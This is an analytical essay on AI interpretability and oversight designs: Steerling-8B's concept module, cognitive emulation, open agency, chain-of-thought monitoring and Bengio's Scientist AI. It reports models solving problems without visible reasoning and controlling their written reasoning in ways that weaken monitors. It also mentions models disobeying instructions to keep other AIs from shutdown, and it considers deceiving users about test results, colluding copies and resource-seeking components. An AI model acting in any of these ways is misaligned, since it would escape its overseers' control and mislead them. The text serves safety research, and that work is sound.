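Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts large enough, so it had AI models write one. Its program cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model attached free-form tags to each. The program grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded incoherent clusters, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then learned to apply these names and labelled about 11 billion passages of training text.

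Each label covers a whole passage and does not mark the words that express the concept. During training, the model therefore combines its scores for the individual tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ)

Token scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 combine to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training pushes this number up if the passage has the label.

The company also checked whether the names made sense to people. Nine annotators saw words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, but not the concept's name. They found a recognisable concept in 55 percent of cases and judged 17 percent incoherent. In a second round, annotators rated names for 34 concepts without knowing where each name came from. The AI's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or lower.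 This is decent evidence that most names suit the passages they came from, but it does not show that a concept keeps that meaning inside Steerling-8B.

An experiment on leakage shows how easily a concept's meaning can drift from its name. For part of the training, Guide Labs replaced the model's own concept scores with the true labels, much as Koh and colleagues had done. It lowered the share of replaced scores to half in one small model and kept it there, and lowered it to zero in another. Both models did equally well on capability tests. But when an AI judge compared each concept's name with the words the concept made more likely, the first model reached about 3.7 out of 5 and the second stayed near 2.6. Developers who looked only at capability would not have noticed that the names had become less accurate. Steerling-8B eventually had to work without true labels too. Guide Labs removed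 them only in the last phase of training, and the model's rating afterward was still 3.77.

For safety, the choice of concepts may matter more than the accuracy of their names. About 33,600 of the labels describe what a text is about, such as "infant feeding nutrition" or "blockchain-based digital assets". Roughly 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups and eight concern alignment. If a model learned a concept for deception from texts about deception, the concept could be active when the model writes about a famous fraud but inactive when the model deceives a user about the results of a software test.

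### What the model can do and what the module costs

Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Guide Labs compares it with other open models of similar size, which used about 2 to 16 times as much compute. The first column of scores averages seven benchmarks for the base models. The second averages six benchmarks, some of which differ from the first seven, for the models after further training to follow instructions.

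| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Guide Labs correctly describes the base model as within about 10 percent of the other models' average. But that average includes two models from 2023, and Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 only because it scores better in mathematics, which Guide Labs added more of near the end of training. After the models are trained to follow instructions, Steerling-8B scores roughly 18 to 22 points below the three strongest.

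These scores provide little evidence of how much the concept module weakens the model, because Guide Labs did not train an 8-billion-parameter model without one on the same data. Some of the weakness certainly has other causes. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which writes by filling in hidden tokens in blocks of 64, and Guide Labs found that it had hidden too many tokens late in training. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, recovered from 30 to 46 percent after the company hid fewer tokens and changed the mix of training text.

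The better evidence about the penalty for interpretability comes from pairs of smaller models with and without the module. Guide Labs concludes from these that the penalty is small and stays fixed as models scale. The June report describes the comparison as covering three orders of magnitude of computing, but the budgets it lists for the small models run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Within that range, the two kinds of model overlap only over a factor of about ten. Steerling-8B extends the range a great deal, but it has no counterpart without the module.

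The fitted curves also can't show that the performance penalty stays constant. Taken literally, they imply that with unlimited computing the models with the module would predict text better than those without it. The researchers explain more plausibly that the module holds about 89 percent of all parameters in the smallest model, which makes the small models unusually poor and the improvement with size look too steep. The comparison therefore gives some reason to doubt that the penalty grows quickly, but it is weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

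The module makes up about 4 percent of the 8-billion-parameter model, and Guide Labs expects it to make up less than 1 percent of a frontier model. That estimate assumes the number of concepts stays the same, but the company hopes to reach millions of concepts, and a more capable model would presumably need more of them. The module stores two lists of 4,096 numbers for each named concept, so a million concepts would need about 8 billion numbers, as many as the whole model has now, unless someone found a way to compress them.

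Steerling-8B is also far smaller than a frontier model. Its training took about 7.6 × 10²² operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵, about 130 times as many. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B solved 8.5 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, while frontier models solve nearly all of them.

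### Whether larger models become easier to read

Guide Labs makes a more surprising claim as well, that models with a concept module become more interpretable as they grow. It tracks four measures:

- how well the model's concept scores match the labels
- how little the named and discovered parts overlap
- how much of the output comes from concepts rather than the residual
- how well the words that each concept promotes match its name

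All four measures improved with more computing in the small models. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that increasing model size mainly improved the first two, while more training text improved the match between concepts and their names.

Having such measures is an advantage because developers can predict them before an expensive training run. Three of the four predictions for Steerling-8B were close, and the overlap was smaller than predicted. But training directly rewards the model for matching the labels, separating the two parts and leaving little to the residual. Larger models are generally better at whatever their training rewards, so some improvement with size was to be expected.

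The overlap measure also got worse at two points in Steerling-8B's own training. Madsen and colleagues report that it rose sharply late in the main run, fell to 1.55 after a later correction, and rose again to 2.86 during instruction training. They are unsure why. The named and discovered concepts are therefore less clearly separated in the version that answers users' questions than in the base model, and that version's overlap is larger than the 2.19 predicted from the small models.

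None of the four measures would detect a named concept that carries extra information, or show how the 32 layers before the module produced their result. Guide Labs says it does not claim that the whole model is understandable.

### Whether the named concepts drive the output

A short, anonymous forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model's internal activity to match labels could make it look interpretable without the labelled concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The poster compares this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model against the same signals that people use to monitor it. A model trained that way could learn to produce reassuring signals without changing its behaviour. The poster says they are sceptical and asks interpretability researchers for their views.

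The objection is wrong about the last step, where each active named concept adds a definite amount to each token's score and the model uses that score. It is much stronger about the earlier steps, because the module splits h into concepts only after the transformer has finished its computation. If the transformer has already settled on a false answer to please the user, the active concepts may be "software testing" and "formal tone". Both would be accurate and contribute to the wording, but neither would be the reason the answer is false.

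Experiments that change one concept at a time could test how much the names matter. In one such experiment, Guide Labs amplified a concept and had an AI judge rate the resulting text from 0 to 2, both for how strongly it expressed the concept and for quality. Over 72 random concepts, amplification raised the expression score from 0.03 to 1.07. Putting the concept's name and description in the prompt instead gave a slightly lower expression score (0.91) but much higher quality (1.59 compared with 0.97). About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers amplified them.

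The researchers concluded that the model's training had never included such interventions, so they trained it to respond to them. Both scores then improved, to 1.25 and 1.06. This training made the concepts better controls, but the improvement is poor evidence that the model relied on them when nobody intervened. A developer could train a model to write about gardening whenever someone presses a certain button, but that would not show why it writes about gardening when nobody presses it.

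Removing a concept would be a more informative test. If a named concept drives an output, the output should change when researchers remove that concept and keep the discovered concepts and the residual fixed. It should also change in the way the name suggests, and more than when they remove an unrelated concept of equal strength. Guide Labs describes a method for suppressing concepts, and its 2025 post shows a few successful examples, but the technical report gives scores only for amplification. Simply subtracting the concept from the model's calculation made unrelated words such as "breakpoints" more likely, so the researchers added a filter that lowers the scores only of words associated with the concept. Such a filter could keep a model from mentioning a subject that still influences its answer.

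To measure leakage, researchers could replace the finished model's concept scores with correct labels and see how much worse its predictions become. If they became much worse, that would suggest the scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, although mistakes in the labels could explain some of the difference. Guide Labs made this substitution during training but does not report it as a test of the finished model. Because the weights of Steerling-8B are public, outside researchers could run both experiments.

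The other two kinds of explanation that Guide Labs offers need similar care. The first finds which words of a prompt mattered by comparing each word with the marker for a hidden token. The model saw that marker constantly in training, so it is a more natural stand-in for a missing word than most methods use. The second, as described in the technical report, is a search for training passages that resemble the output. Guide Labs does not claim in the report that those passages caused the output, although its release post promises to trace an output to the training data that "drove" it.

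If the removal tests succeeded, a developer could use Steerling-8B's concepts to find out which subjects influenced an answer, and perhaps to correct some unwanted associations without retraining. The developer would still need behavioural tests for failures such as flattering users or exceeding instructions.

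## Systems that reason in readable steps

Steerling-8B's concept module describes the end of a calculation, after 32 unreadable layers have done most of the computation. Other designers divide a task among several components that pass their work to one another in language or code people can follow. Each component may be a black box, since these designers don't try to read inside the networks. Carlsmith's "open agency" is one name for this idea, but the version that restricted the components most came from a company.

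### Cognitive emulation

In February 2023 Conjecture, a London start-up that works on AI alignment, proposed "cognitive emulation", which meant building AI that solves problems through the same steps a person would take. A chess program of this kind would play well because it reasoned about the game as good human players do. Conjecture wanted to copy the steps of human reasoning rather than the brain's neurons, so a component could run on a neural network or ordinary code, as long as it produced the same output as the human step and did nothing else that went unnoticed.

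Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) recommends building systems from components, using language models sparingly and training each one for a specific, predictable task. For example, a firm automating its expenses checks could use a small language model to read the amount on each receipt, ordinary code to add up the amounts, and a written rule to send any claim above £500 to a manager. A clerk who finds the rule too strict can change it. Nobody can follow how the model reads a receipt, but the firm knows which step is opaque. Conjecture wanted to use as little unexplained computation as possible and to keep track of where it remained.

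Conjecture also wanted to limit what the whole system could do. Laws, audits and workplace rules are designed for a world where nobody has much more than human ability, so they might still work for a system that stays within that range. Conjecture accepted that its systems would be weaker than superintelligence and considered this an advantage. It hoped that people would use them to solve the harder alignment problems before anyone built something stronger.

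Conjecture claimed that a well-built system would come with guarantees about what it would do and why, leaving misuse by people as the main risk. The published design doesn't support a claim that strong. The receipt reader might misread £10.00 as £1,000 on a rare kind of receipt, and only testing would show how often. The limit on ability also depends on how people run the system. A thousand copies working at a thousand times human speed could do things that no person could, even if every step looked human. Connor Leahy, one of Conjecture's founders, said in an interview that he expected it would be straightforward to make such a system superhuman by changing some variables, and that the case for its safety would then fail.

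Human thinking is also less readable than the proposal requires. Chess players calculate a few moves ahead, but they choose most moves by a feeling for good positions that they have built up over many games and can't turn into rules. A component that imitated this feeling would probably be another opaque network. Conjecture acknowledged that much human intuition is unexplained too.

### What Conjecture has built

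Conjecture shared few technical details in 2023 because it thought other companies were racing to build powerful AI. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) sets out a five-phase plan, with cognitive emulation as the last phase.

The first phase is Tactics, a platform on which a programmer can call a language model with one line of code and publish the result as an online service. The second is a programming language called CTAC, which Leahy and Alfour describe as an early proof of concept. CTAC borrows an idea from a language for writing mathematical proofs: a program can try a step and restore the previous state if the step fails. An AI system could use this to discard a failed line of reasoning completely. In tutorials from the same month, Conjecture showed programmers how to build a text game and a copy of a popular web game. These tools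 may be useful, but small games can't show whether a capable system built this way would be safe.

The third phase would join many small programs into a large system. Leahy and Alfour's model for this is Voyager, an earlier project by other researchers in which GPT-4 learned to play Minecraft. GPT-4 wrote short programs, saved the ones that worked and reused them in later programs. It acted on the game only through these programs, so a person could in principle read every one before it ran. However, Leahy and Alfour show how Voyager's library of saved programs deteriorated. The early programs were sensible, such as one for making a chest, but later additions included oddly specific ones, such as a second version of a program for mining exactly five pieces of coal. Muehlhauser's doubt about whether large rule systems stay readable also applies to such a library.

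In the fourth phase, developers would teach a network one piece of knowledge at a time and check what it had learned after each lesson. Ideally they would start with a model that had learned patterns but no facts, but Conjecture could not afford to train one. Leahy and Alfour say they have made significant progress on this research, though they give no measurements. By the end of 2024, the company had published tools for building readable systems but no cognitive emulation that outsiders could test.

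### Open agency and a worked example

The Oxford researcher Eric Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, proposes a similar division of labour without limiting the models' ability. He contrasts it with the usual picture of advanced AI, a single agent that plans in private and then acts. In an open agency, some models propose plans, others criticise them, others carry out the chosen steps within a set time and budget, and others monitor the results. The system discards most proposals, and a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Drexler writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so a very capable model could fill any of these roles.

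Suppose a city council asks such a system to design a trial of lower speed limits, and four components do the work.

| Component | What an auditor sees | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | The search terms and a list of 20 studies | Why it ranked these studies above others |
| Summary | 200 words on each study, next to the original | Why it kept some details and dropped others |
| Plan | A six-month trial on 12 named streets, with reasons | Whether the stated reasons were the ones that decided the matter |
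| Check | A list of points examined, and a verdict | What it noticed but left out of the list |

If a summary reports that injuries fell by 30 percent but omits that the police changed how they recorded injuries that year, an auditor can find the omission by reading the study. If the search left out several studies that found no effect, the omission is harder to notice. The conclusion could then be biased even if every later step were accurate, and the auditor would have to run another search to discover the missing studies.

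An auditor can also intervene by correcting a summary. The planner then receives the corrected version and may write a different plan. The text therefore passes Gao and colleagues' test of whether changing a readable part changes the output. Unlike Steerling-8B's concepts, the text also contains all the information that passes between components if they exchange nothing else, although some of it may be in a form that people miss.

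This restriction makes the system less capable. The planner gets only 4,000 words of summaries from twenty studies that total 160,000 words. If the summaries omit a detail it needs, its plan will be worse. The developers could let the planner open the original studies, but then the summaries would no longer show everything that shaped the plan. Designers of concept bottlenecks face the same choice when they decide whether to add a side channel to recover lost performance.

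### Whether such systems would be capable enough

Dividing a task also creates more places for it to go wrong. If each of four components works correctly 95 percent of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the whole system succeeds about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). With 20 components, the figure is 36 percent. A checker that sends faulty work back can recover much of the lost reliability, but repeating the work takes more computing. One commenter on Drexler's essay guesses that having many models work on the same question and comparing their answers would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware.

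Drexler thinks the comparison with a single agent is misleading for large tasks. Building a factory or developing a drug takes many skills over a long period, and somebody has to plan, manage, report and audit in any case. He thinks merging all this into one opaque process would have disadvantages and would only seem simpler. He accepts that a single agent may be better at narrow tasks that need quick decisions, such as driving.

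This is a good reply for slow and important decisions, where a readable record is also most valuable. It is less convincing when companies compete on speed. Another commenter doubted that an open agency could act fast enough to defend people against a hostile AI. The answer was that models could do much of the evaluation instead of people. That would make the system faster, but fewer people would read the steps that were supposed to make it safe.

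This objection applies more strongly to cognitive emulation than to Drexler's design, because cognitive emulation restricts the components as well as the connections between them. A system that takes only steps a person would take can't use a method no person would think of, and some of the value of advanced AI may come from such methods.

### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Critics of these designs also argue that a system made only of weak components may be unable to do difficult research, while a planner strong enough to do it might have aims of its own. The developers would then again have to align an opaque model. In the speed-limit example, such a planner could favour plans that served its aims and give respectable reasons for them.

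Defenders can reply that the planner can only write, not spend money or put up signs. Other models compete with it and criticise its proposals, and it doesn't need to remember earlier tasks. Carlsmith thinks that components with so few options are probably easier to make safe than a single agent that does everything. This seems right, but it depends on critics that detect bad plans. If copies of one model fill all four roles, the critic will probably miss the same flaws as the planner, and the copies might even cooperate. Drexler therefore wants diverse and independent evaluators. To find out whether two models are independent enough, developers would have to give the critic plans with known flaws and count how many it misses, which is ordinary empirical safety work.

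Even harmless components can produce a bad result together. Suppose the planner picks the 12 streets with the most injuries last year because they need help most, and the checker confirms the injury figures and the budget. Streets with unusually many injuries one year tend to have fewer the next, even if nobody changes anything, so the lower speed limit would appear to have caused this improvement. An auditor who read one step at a time would find a sensible reason for each.

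The same thing could happen with more serious consequences. A commenter on Drexler's essay points out that the parts of an open agency would be under great pressure to obtain larger budgets. A component with more money and computing power usually gets better results, so developers who keep the best-performing components may unintentionally favour those that are good at acquiring resources.

Drexler's precautions are small steps, several independent monitors, and fixed limits on time and money. Conjecture would also avoid end-to-end training, which adjusts all the components together to improve the final result. Such training could teach the components to use words in ways that help one another but mislead human readers. These precautions are sensible, but they don't establish that a system made of safe parts is safe. A neural network can be dangerous even though each of its weights is only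 a number and harmless by itself. Developers would have to test the assembled system, and retest it whenever they replaced a component.

### The written reasoning of current models

Frontier models already write out a readable chain of thought before they answer, not because anyone designed it for safety but because it helps them solve harder problems. Part of the benefit comes from the structure of a transformer. A network with 100 layers can perform only about 100 operations in a row before it produces a token, and a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only through a token the model has written. A calculation that needs a longer sequence of operations therefore has to pass through text, much as a person doing long division writes down intermediate results.

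A monitor can read this text. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of a system as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching only actions and outputs. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released data and code for measuring this. Their measure, g-mean², multiplies two rates:

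g-mean² = (share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags) × (share of good behaviour that it leaves alone)

A monitor that flags 80 percent of misbehaviour and leaves 90 percent of good behaviour alone scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it leaves no good behaviour alone.

A monitor can score well even if the reasoning is not a complete or faithful explanation, as long as the text reveals the misbehaviour. The link between text and answer is looser here than in an open agency whose components exchange only text, because a model's attention layers can draw on its internal activity at every earlier token as well as on the words. The model might settle on an answer early and then write a justification that played no part in the choice. Researchers can test for this by changing a step in the reasoning. If the answer stays the same when it should have changed, the model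 was probably not relying on that step.

Even when a model's reasoning influences its actions, that reasoning can contain mistakes, as it did in the Mythos 5 incident, and a monitor that relies on the reasoning may repeat them.

### Hard problems without visible reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls readable reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Its contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and AISI. One reason to call it fragile is that training usually rewards a model for its answers, and a model can reach a right answer through reasoning that people can't understand. OpenAI mentions concerns that the reasoning could become less informative if training methods or data change, or simply as models get larger.

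In one reassuring early result, several frontier models did surprisingly badly when OpenAI told them to control what they wrote in their reasoning. Larger models did somewhat better, but models got worse when they had more time to think. OpenAI took this poor control as a sign that models might also be unable to disguise their reasoning from a monitor.

Newer models have weakened that reassurance. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.) drew on interviews with 25 experts and warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless people acted. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) had reported, from tests of unreleased models, that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some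 were weakening faster than expected.

Models have improved most clearly at solving problems without writing anything down. According to AISI figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take the student about six minutes at most. Recent models were also better at controlling what their written reasoning contained, although they still had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this control only when models were explicitly instructed to use it, so the result does not show how often they do so in ordinary use.

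OpenAI's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion. In documentation quoted in the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company acknowledges that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. The commentary predicts that monitoring models by reading their reasoning will probably never be easier than it is now. It also expresses doubt that OpenAI has a promising substitute, although the company is investing in other methods.

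One possible cause is better pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. If this is why models can do more without writing out their reasoning, developers can't easily avoid the change, because they improve pretraining to make models more capable in general. Adjusting only the later phases of training might then do little to restore visible reasoning.

The same trend would make an open agency harder to audit. In the speed-limit example, the auditor sees only what passes between the four components. If the planner can do thinking unseen that would take a person a few minutes, the auditor can still follow most of the work. If it can do 40 minutes' worth, it could compare several trials and choose one before writing anything. AISI's figures are for mathematics and may not apply to planning, but in any field, the more a component can do without writing, the less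 its written steps may reveal. Developers could divide the work into smaller steps, at a higher cost, but they would first have to measure how much each component can do without writing.

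## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to have no goals

Unseen reasoning in an AI is most worrying if the AI may be using it to pursue goals its developers didn't intend. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, wants to remove that worry by training an AI with no goals of its own. He calls his proposed system "Scientist AI" and launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. Its core is a neural network that estimates how likely statements are to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) argues mathematically that, under certain assumptions, training such a network is very unlikely to produce a dangerous one.

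Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that current models get unwanted goals from two parts of their training. They pick up human drives such as self-preservation from imitating human text, and they learn to pursue whatever brings rewards when they are trained with rewards. He suspects imitation matters more than people assume, because models have disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from being shut down. Rewards don't obviously explain that behaviour, but imitation might, since people often protect others like themselves.

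### How the predictor would learn

Suppose a newspaper columnist writes, "Fernhill Bank will fail this year." (The bank and its numbers are invented.) An ordinary language model trained on the column learns to produce sentences like this one. Scientist AI's training data would instead contain the record "A columnist wrote on 3 March that Fernhill Bank will fail this year", which is true whatever happens to the bank. Bengio and colleagues call this form a communication act. They reserve a second form, factual syntax, for direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs, proven theorems, and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. Engineers would decide which sources count as verified, so nobody would have to check each sentence. The July paper lists what the software that converts data into these forms must do, but gives no algorithm for it.

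The sentence "Fernhill Bank will fail this year", written as a fact, is one of these hypotheses. Whenever a record reports a claim, the system has to consider during training whether the claim's truth helps explain why someone made it. Other possible explanations are that the columnist has seen the bank's accounts or just wants attention. Training favours explanations that fit many records. The project overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes an imagined internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. The system would learn more about the people making the claims, without necessarily treating the claims as true.

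The network's target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a hypothesis once the evidence has been taken into account. It starts from a prior, the probability before the evidence. If F means that the bank fails and E is the column, the posterior is

P(F | E) = P(F) × P(E | F) / P(E)

Suppose 2 percent of similar banks fail in a year, and the columnist would write this sentence about 60 percent of the banks that go on to fail and 10 percent of the rest. The posterior is then

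0.02 × 0.6 / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.11

The probability rises from 11 percent to about 42 percent if a second, equally reliable columnist independently writes the same thing, but it doesn't change if the second columnist copied the first. To estimate the probability correctly, the system therefore has to account for why people say things as well as how many people say them.

Scientist AI's prior would cover an enormous range of causal models of the world, with more weight on those with short descriptions. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over so many models, so a neural network would learn to approximate it. Its training error would be zero only if all its answers matched the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest because they don't depend on their possible effects, though an honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

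The last part of the design, consequence-invariance, is that training must not reward a prediction for its consequences. An AI rewarded for the accuracy of its future forecasts could gain by announcing that Fernhill will fail, because the announcement might start a panic that makes it true. Scientist AI would learn only from data collected beforehand. If one of its forecasts caused a panic, developers could include the panic as an ordinary event in the data for a later training run, but they could not reward or penalise the network for it or use it to choose between versions of the network.

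The formal definition involves swapping future outcomes that were equally likely beforehand, such as heads and tails in a coin toss. Training must treat the network the same way after the swap, so training can't favour one outcome over the other. In a toy example, a number moves up or down at random and the network's predictions nudge it. A network with this symmetry can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. But it could steer towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged. The symmetry therefore rules out many goals but not all. Bengio and colleagues require it only of the training process, since a half-trained network will almost certainly lack it, and they say the symmetry is difficult to confirm from behaviour alone.

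### What people could read

A second trained component, the Explainer, writes hypotheses that might help to answer a question. The predictor then estimates how likely each hypothesis is and how likely the answer would be if it were true. For Fernhill, the Explainer might write, "The columnist had seen the bank's accounts." If the predictor gives this a probability of 20 percent, and gives the bank a 35 percent chance of failing if it is true and 5 percent if it is false, the result is

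0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.11

A person can see that the forecast depends heavily on what the columnist knew, and can check what that was. If the first number rose to 60 percent, the forecast would rise to 23 percent, so the readable statement affects the answer. But the person can't see why the network chose 20, 35 or 5, because the predictor is still an opaque neural network.

Fornasiere and colleagues describe the written hypotheses as a bottleneck that predictions must pass through, but the July design also lets the predictor answer directly, without any hypotheses. Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the component that writes the hypotheses to be trustworthy, because a neutral predictor would give a misleading hypothesis a low probability. So the case for safety depends much more on how the predictor was trained than on what anyone can read.

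### Checking answers before releasing them

Ordinary code, called the scaffold, decides whether to release an answer. It asks the predictor how likely a particular harm is if the system releases the answer, and how likely it is if the system stays silent. Designers can describe the harm in everyday language, for example "a run on Fernhill Bank". The scaffold then compares the two probabilities by their log-odds, which for a probability p are

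ln(p / (1 − p))

If releasing the forecast would raise the chance of a run from 1 to 3 percent, the log-odds would rise by about 1.1, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor might estimate a 55 percent chance that they would, but the system would withhold the answer if it estimated a 30 percent chance that giving it would lead to harm.

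This check is called a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, its answers would together raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a limit the designers set. They are mainly concerned with harms that a single wrong answer is unlikely to cause. To cause one, a predictor would usually have to underestimate the danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way.

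### The safety bound

The bound compares predictors that have roughly the same training error, which Bengio and colleagues group into bands. It uses two quantities:

- **R_shell** describes networks with random starting weights, before any training. Some share of the networks in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest such share in any band.
- **C_bad** is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

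The probability that training yields a dangerous predictor is then at most

C_bad × R_shell

The proof is that, after training, the dangerous share in any band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of these shares, so it can't be higher than that either.

The limit on the chance of getting a dangerous predictor depends heavily on C_bad. With purely illustrative numbers, if R_shell is one in a billion, the limit is one in a million when C_bad is 1,000 and one in ten when C_bad is 100 million.

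Bengio and colleagues give an example to show why R_shell should be tiny. Suppose Scientist AI checks a mental-health chatbot's messages, and seriously harming 100 users would take 100 misjudged messages per user. If 1 percent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say this number is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

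But we should expect R_shell to be tiny only if the errors are close to independent. A single mistake, such as treating flattery as harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 100 made that mistake, about one in 100 would be dangerous. The errors in Knight and Leveson's separately written programs were not independent. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors might not be rare if the harmful errors have little effect on training error.

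They expect C_bad to be small because nothing in training rewards harm, so dangerous predictors could become more common only by accident. That is a reasonable argument against a deliberate push towards danger, but a weaker one against accidents, because networks with the same error are not all equally likely to result from training. If training happened to make networks that reason in a goal-directed way more likely, C_bad could be very large even if nobody had rewarded a goal.

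### Whether researchers can check the assumptions

Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity can be calculated directly in practice. They propose training many predictors and searching narrow bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the claim would remain unconfirmed if the search found none. By the 3/n rule for clean tests, to support the claim that at most one in a billion predictors in a band is dangerous, researchers would need to sample about 3 billion from that band, find no dangerous ones, and be able to recognise any that were there.

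Even obtaining the samples would be hard, because a network with random weights almost never has a low training error. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to study rare states. To investigate C_bad, researchers could compare dangerous and safe networks with the same error and check whether anything that guides training, such as the direction of the weight updates, differs between them. If something does, training may be concentrating on the dangerous ones.

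Some critics think this kind of guarantee assumes what it is supposed to show. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* raises this objection to an earlier bound from Bengio's group, which holds only if the correct theory of the world is among those the system considers. The note argues that confirming this condition would require checking that the system understands the world well enough to predict harm, which is the problem the bound was meant to solve. The forum that received the note automatically rejected it under a rule against AI-written work, but the argument is worth considering.

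A version of it applies to the July bound. To measure how rare dangerous predictors are, researchers would need a way to recognise them, and they could use the same method to check the finished predictor directly. The assumptions are not completely circular, though, because they concern training in general. Researchers could study them in small networks, where danger may be easier to recognise, and look for a pattern that should hold in larger ones. Applying that pattern to a larger network would still be an empirical inference, which could fail if something changes with size.

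Developers would also need to use the tests carefully. If they discarded every predictor that looked dangerous and retrained until one passed, they would be selecting predictors by their expected consequences, which consequence-invariance appears to forbid even when the aim is to prevent harm.

### What the bound does not cover

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and not as an absolute guarantee. It concerns only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues list several things that it does not establish:

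- **Protection from honest mistakes.** If the data contain no sign of Fernhill's hidden losses, the posterior will be wrong, and so will a predictor that matches it perfectly. The bound would not count that predictor as dangerous, because it uses the posterior's own estimate of harm.
- **Protection from misuse.** A speculator could use an accurate forecast to profit from starting a run on the bank.
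- **Resistance to attacks.** The system would treat "ignore previous instructions" as a record that someone wrote those words, which might make some attacks harder. Nobody has proved that it would stop them.
- **Safety over many answers.** Each answer might pass the guardrail while the total risk became too high. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.01, and the increases simply added up, a one-in-a-million risk would become about 2 percent.
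- **Safety of larger systems.** The bound covers a single predictor. It does not cover several predictors that interact, or agents built on top of one.

Agents matter most for Bengio's longer-term plan, because he accepts that companies want AI that acts. He would build an agent by using the predictor to identify actions likely to achieve a user's goal safely. But an agent that searches through many plans may find harmful ones that the guardrail wrongly approves. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, and its errors are independent, a search through 10,000 harmful plans has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that gets approved.

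Bengio proposes training the agent and the guardrail together as one network, and keeping the agent away from questions on which the guardrail is uncertain. He told 80,000 Hours that much the same mathematics would then protect the agent. The July paper leaves safe agents to future work.

### Goals that nobody rewarded

A predictor might develop goals even if no reward encourages them. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that predicts best may be a consequentialist, meaning that it chooses its outputs for their effects. Training might favor consequentialist reasoning because it works in more situations than rules of thumb do. One commenter objected that this describes an agent trapped in a box and told to make forecasts, whereas developers normally build predictors by fitting a model to past observations.

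Bengio and colleagues accept that a process with goals of its own could arise inside the network. They argue that it would have to either appear in the Explainer's hypotheses or make coordinated errors about harm. Training penalises such errors, and Bengio and colleagues expect predictors that make them to be rare at any level of training error.

However, the penalty could be very small. Training error is an average over many questions, so a predictor could be badly wrong about a few and still have a low average. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give questions about harm enough weight to matter. That should help with harms that designers have thought of. But a predictor that answered every training question well, and made harmful errors only on new kinds of question, would incur no penalty during training. The objection is then that C_bad or R_shell is larger than Bengio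 and colleagues expect, and only evidence about real training can settle it.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

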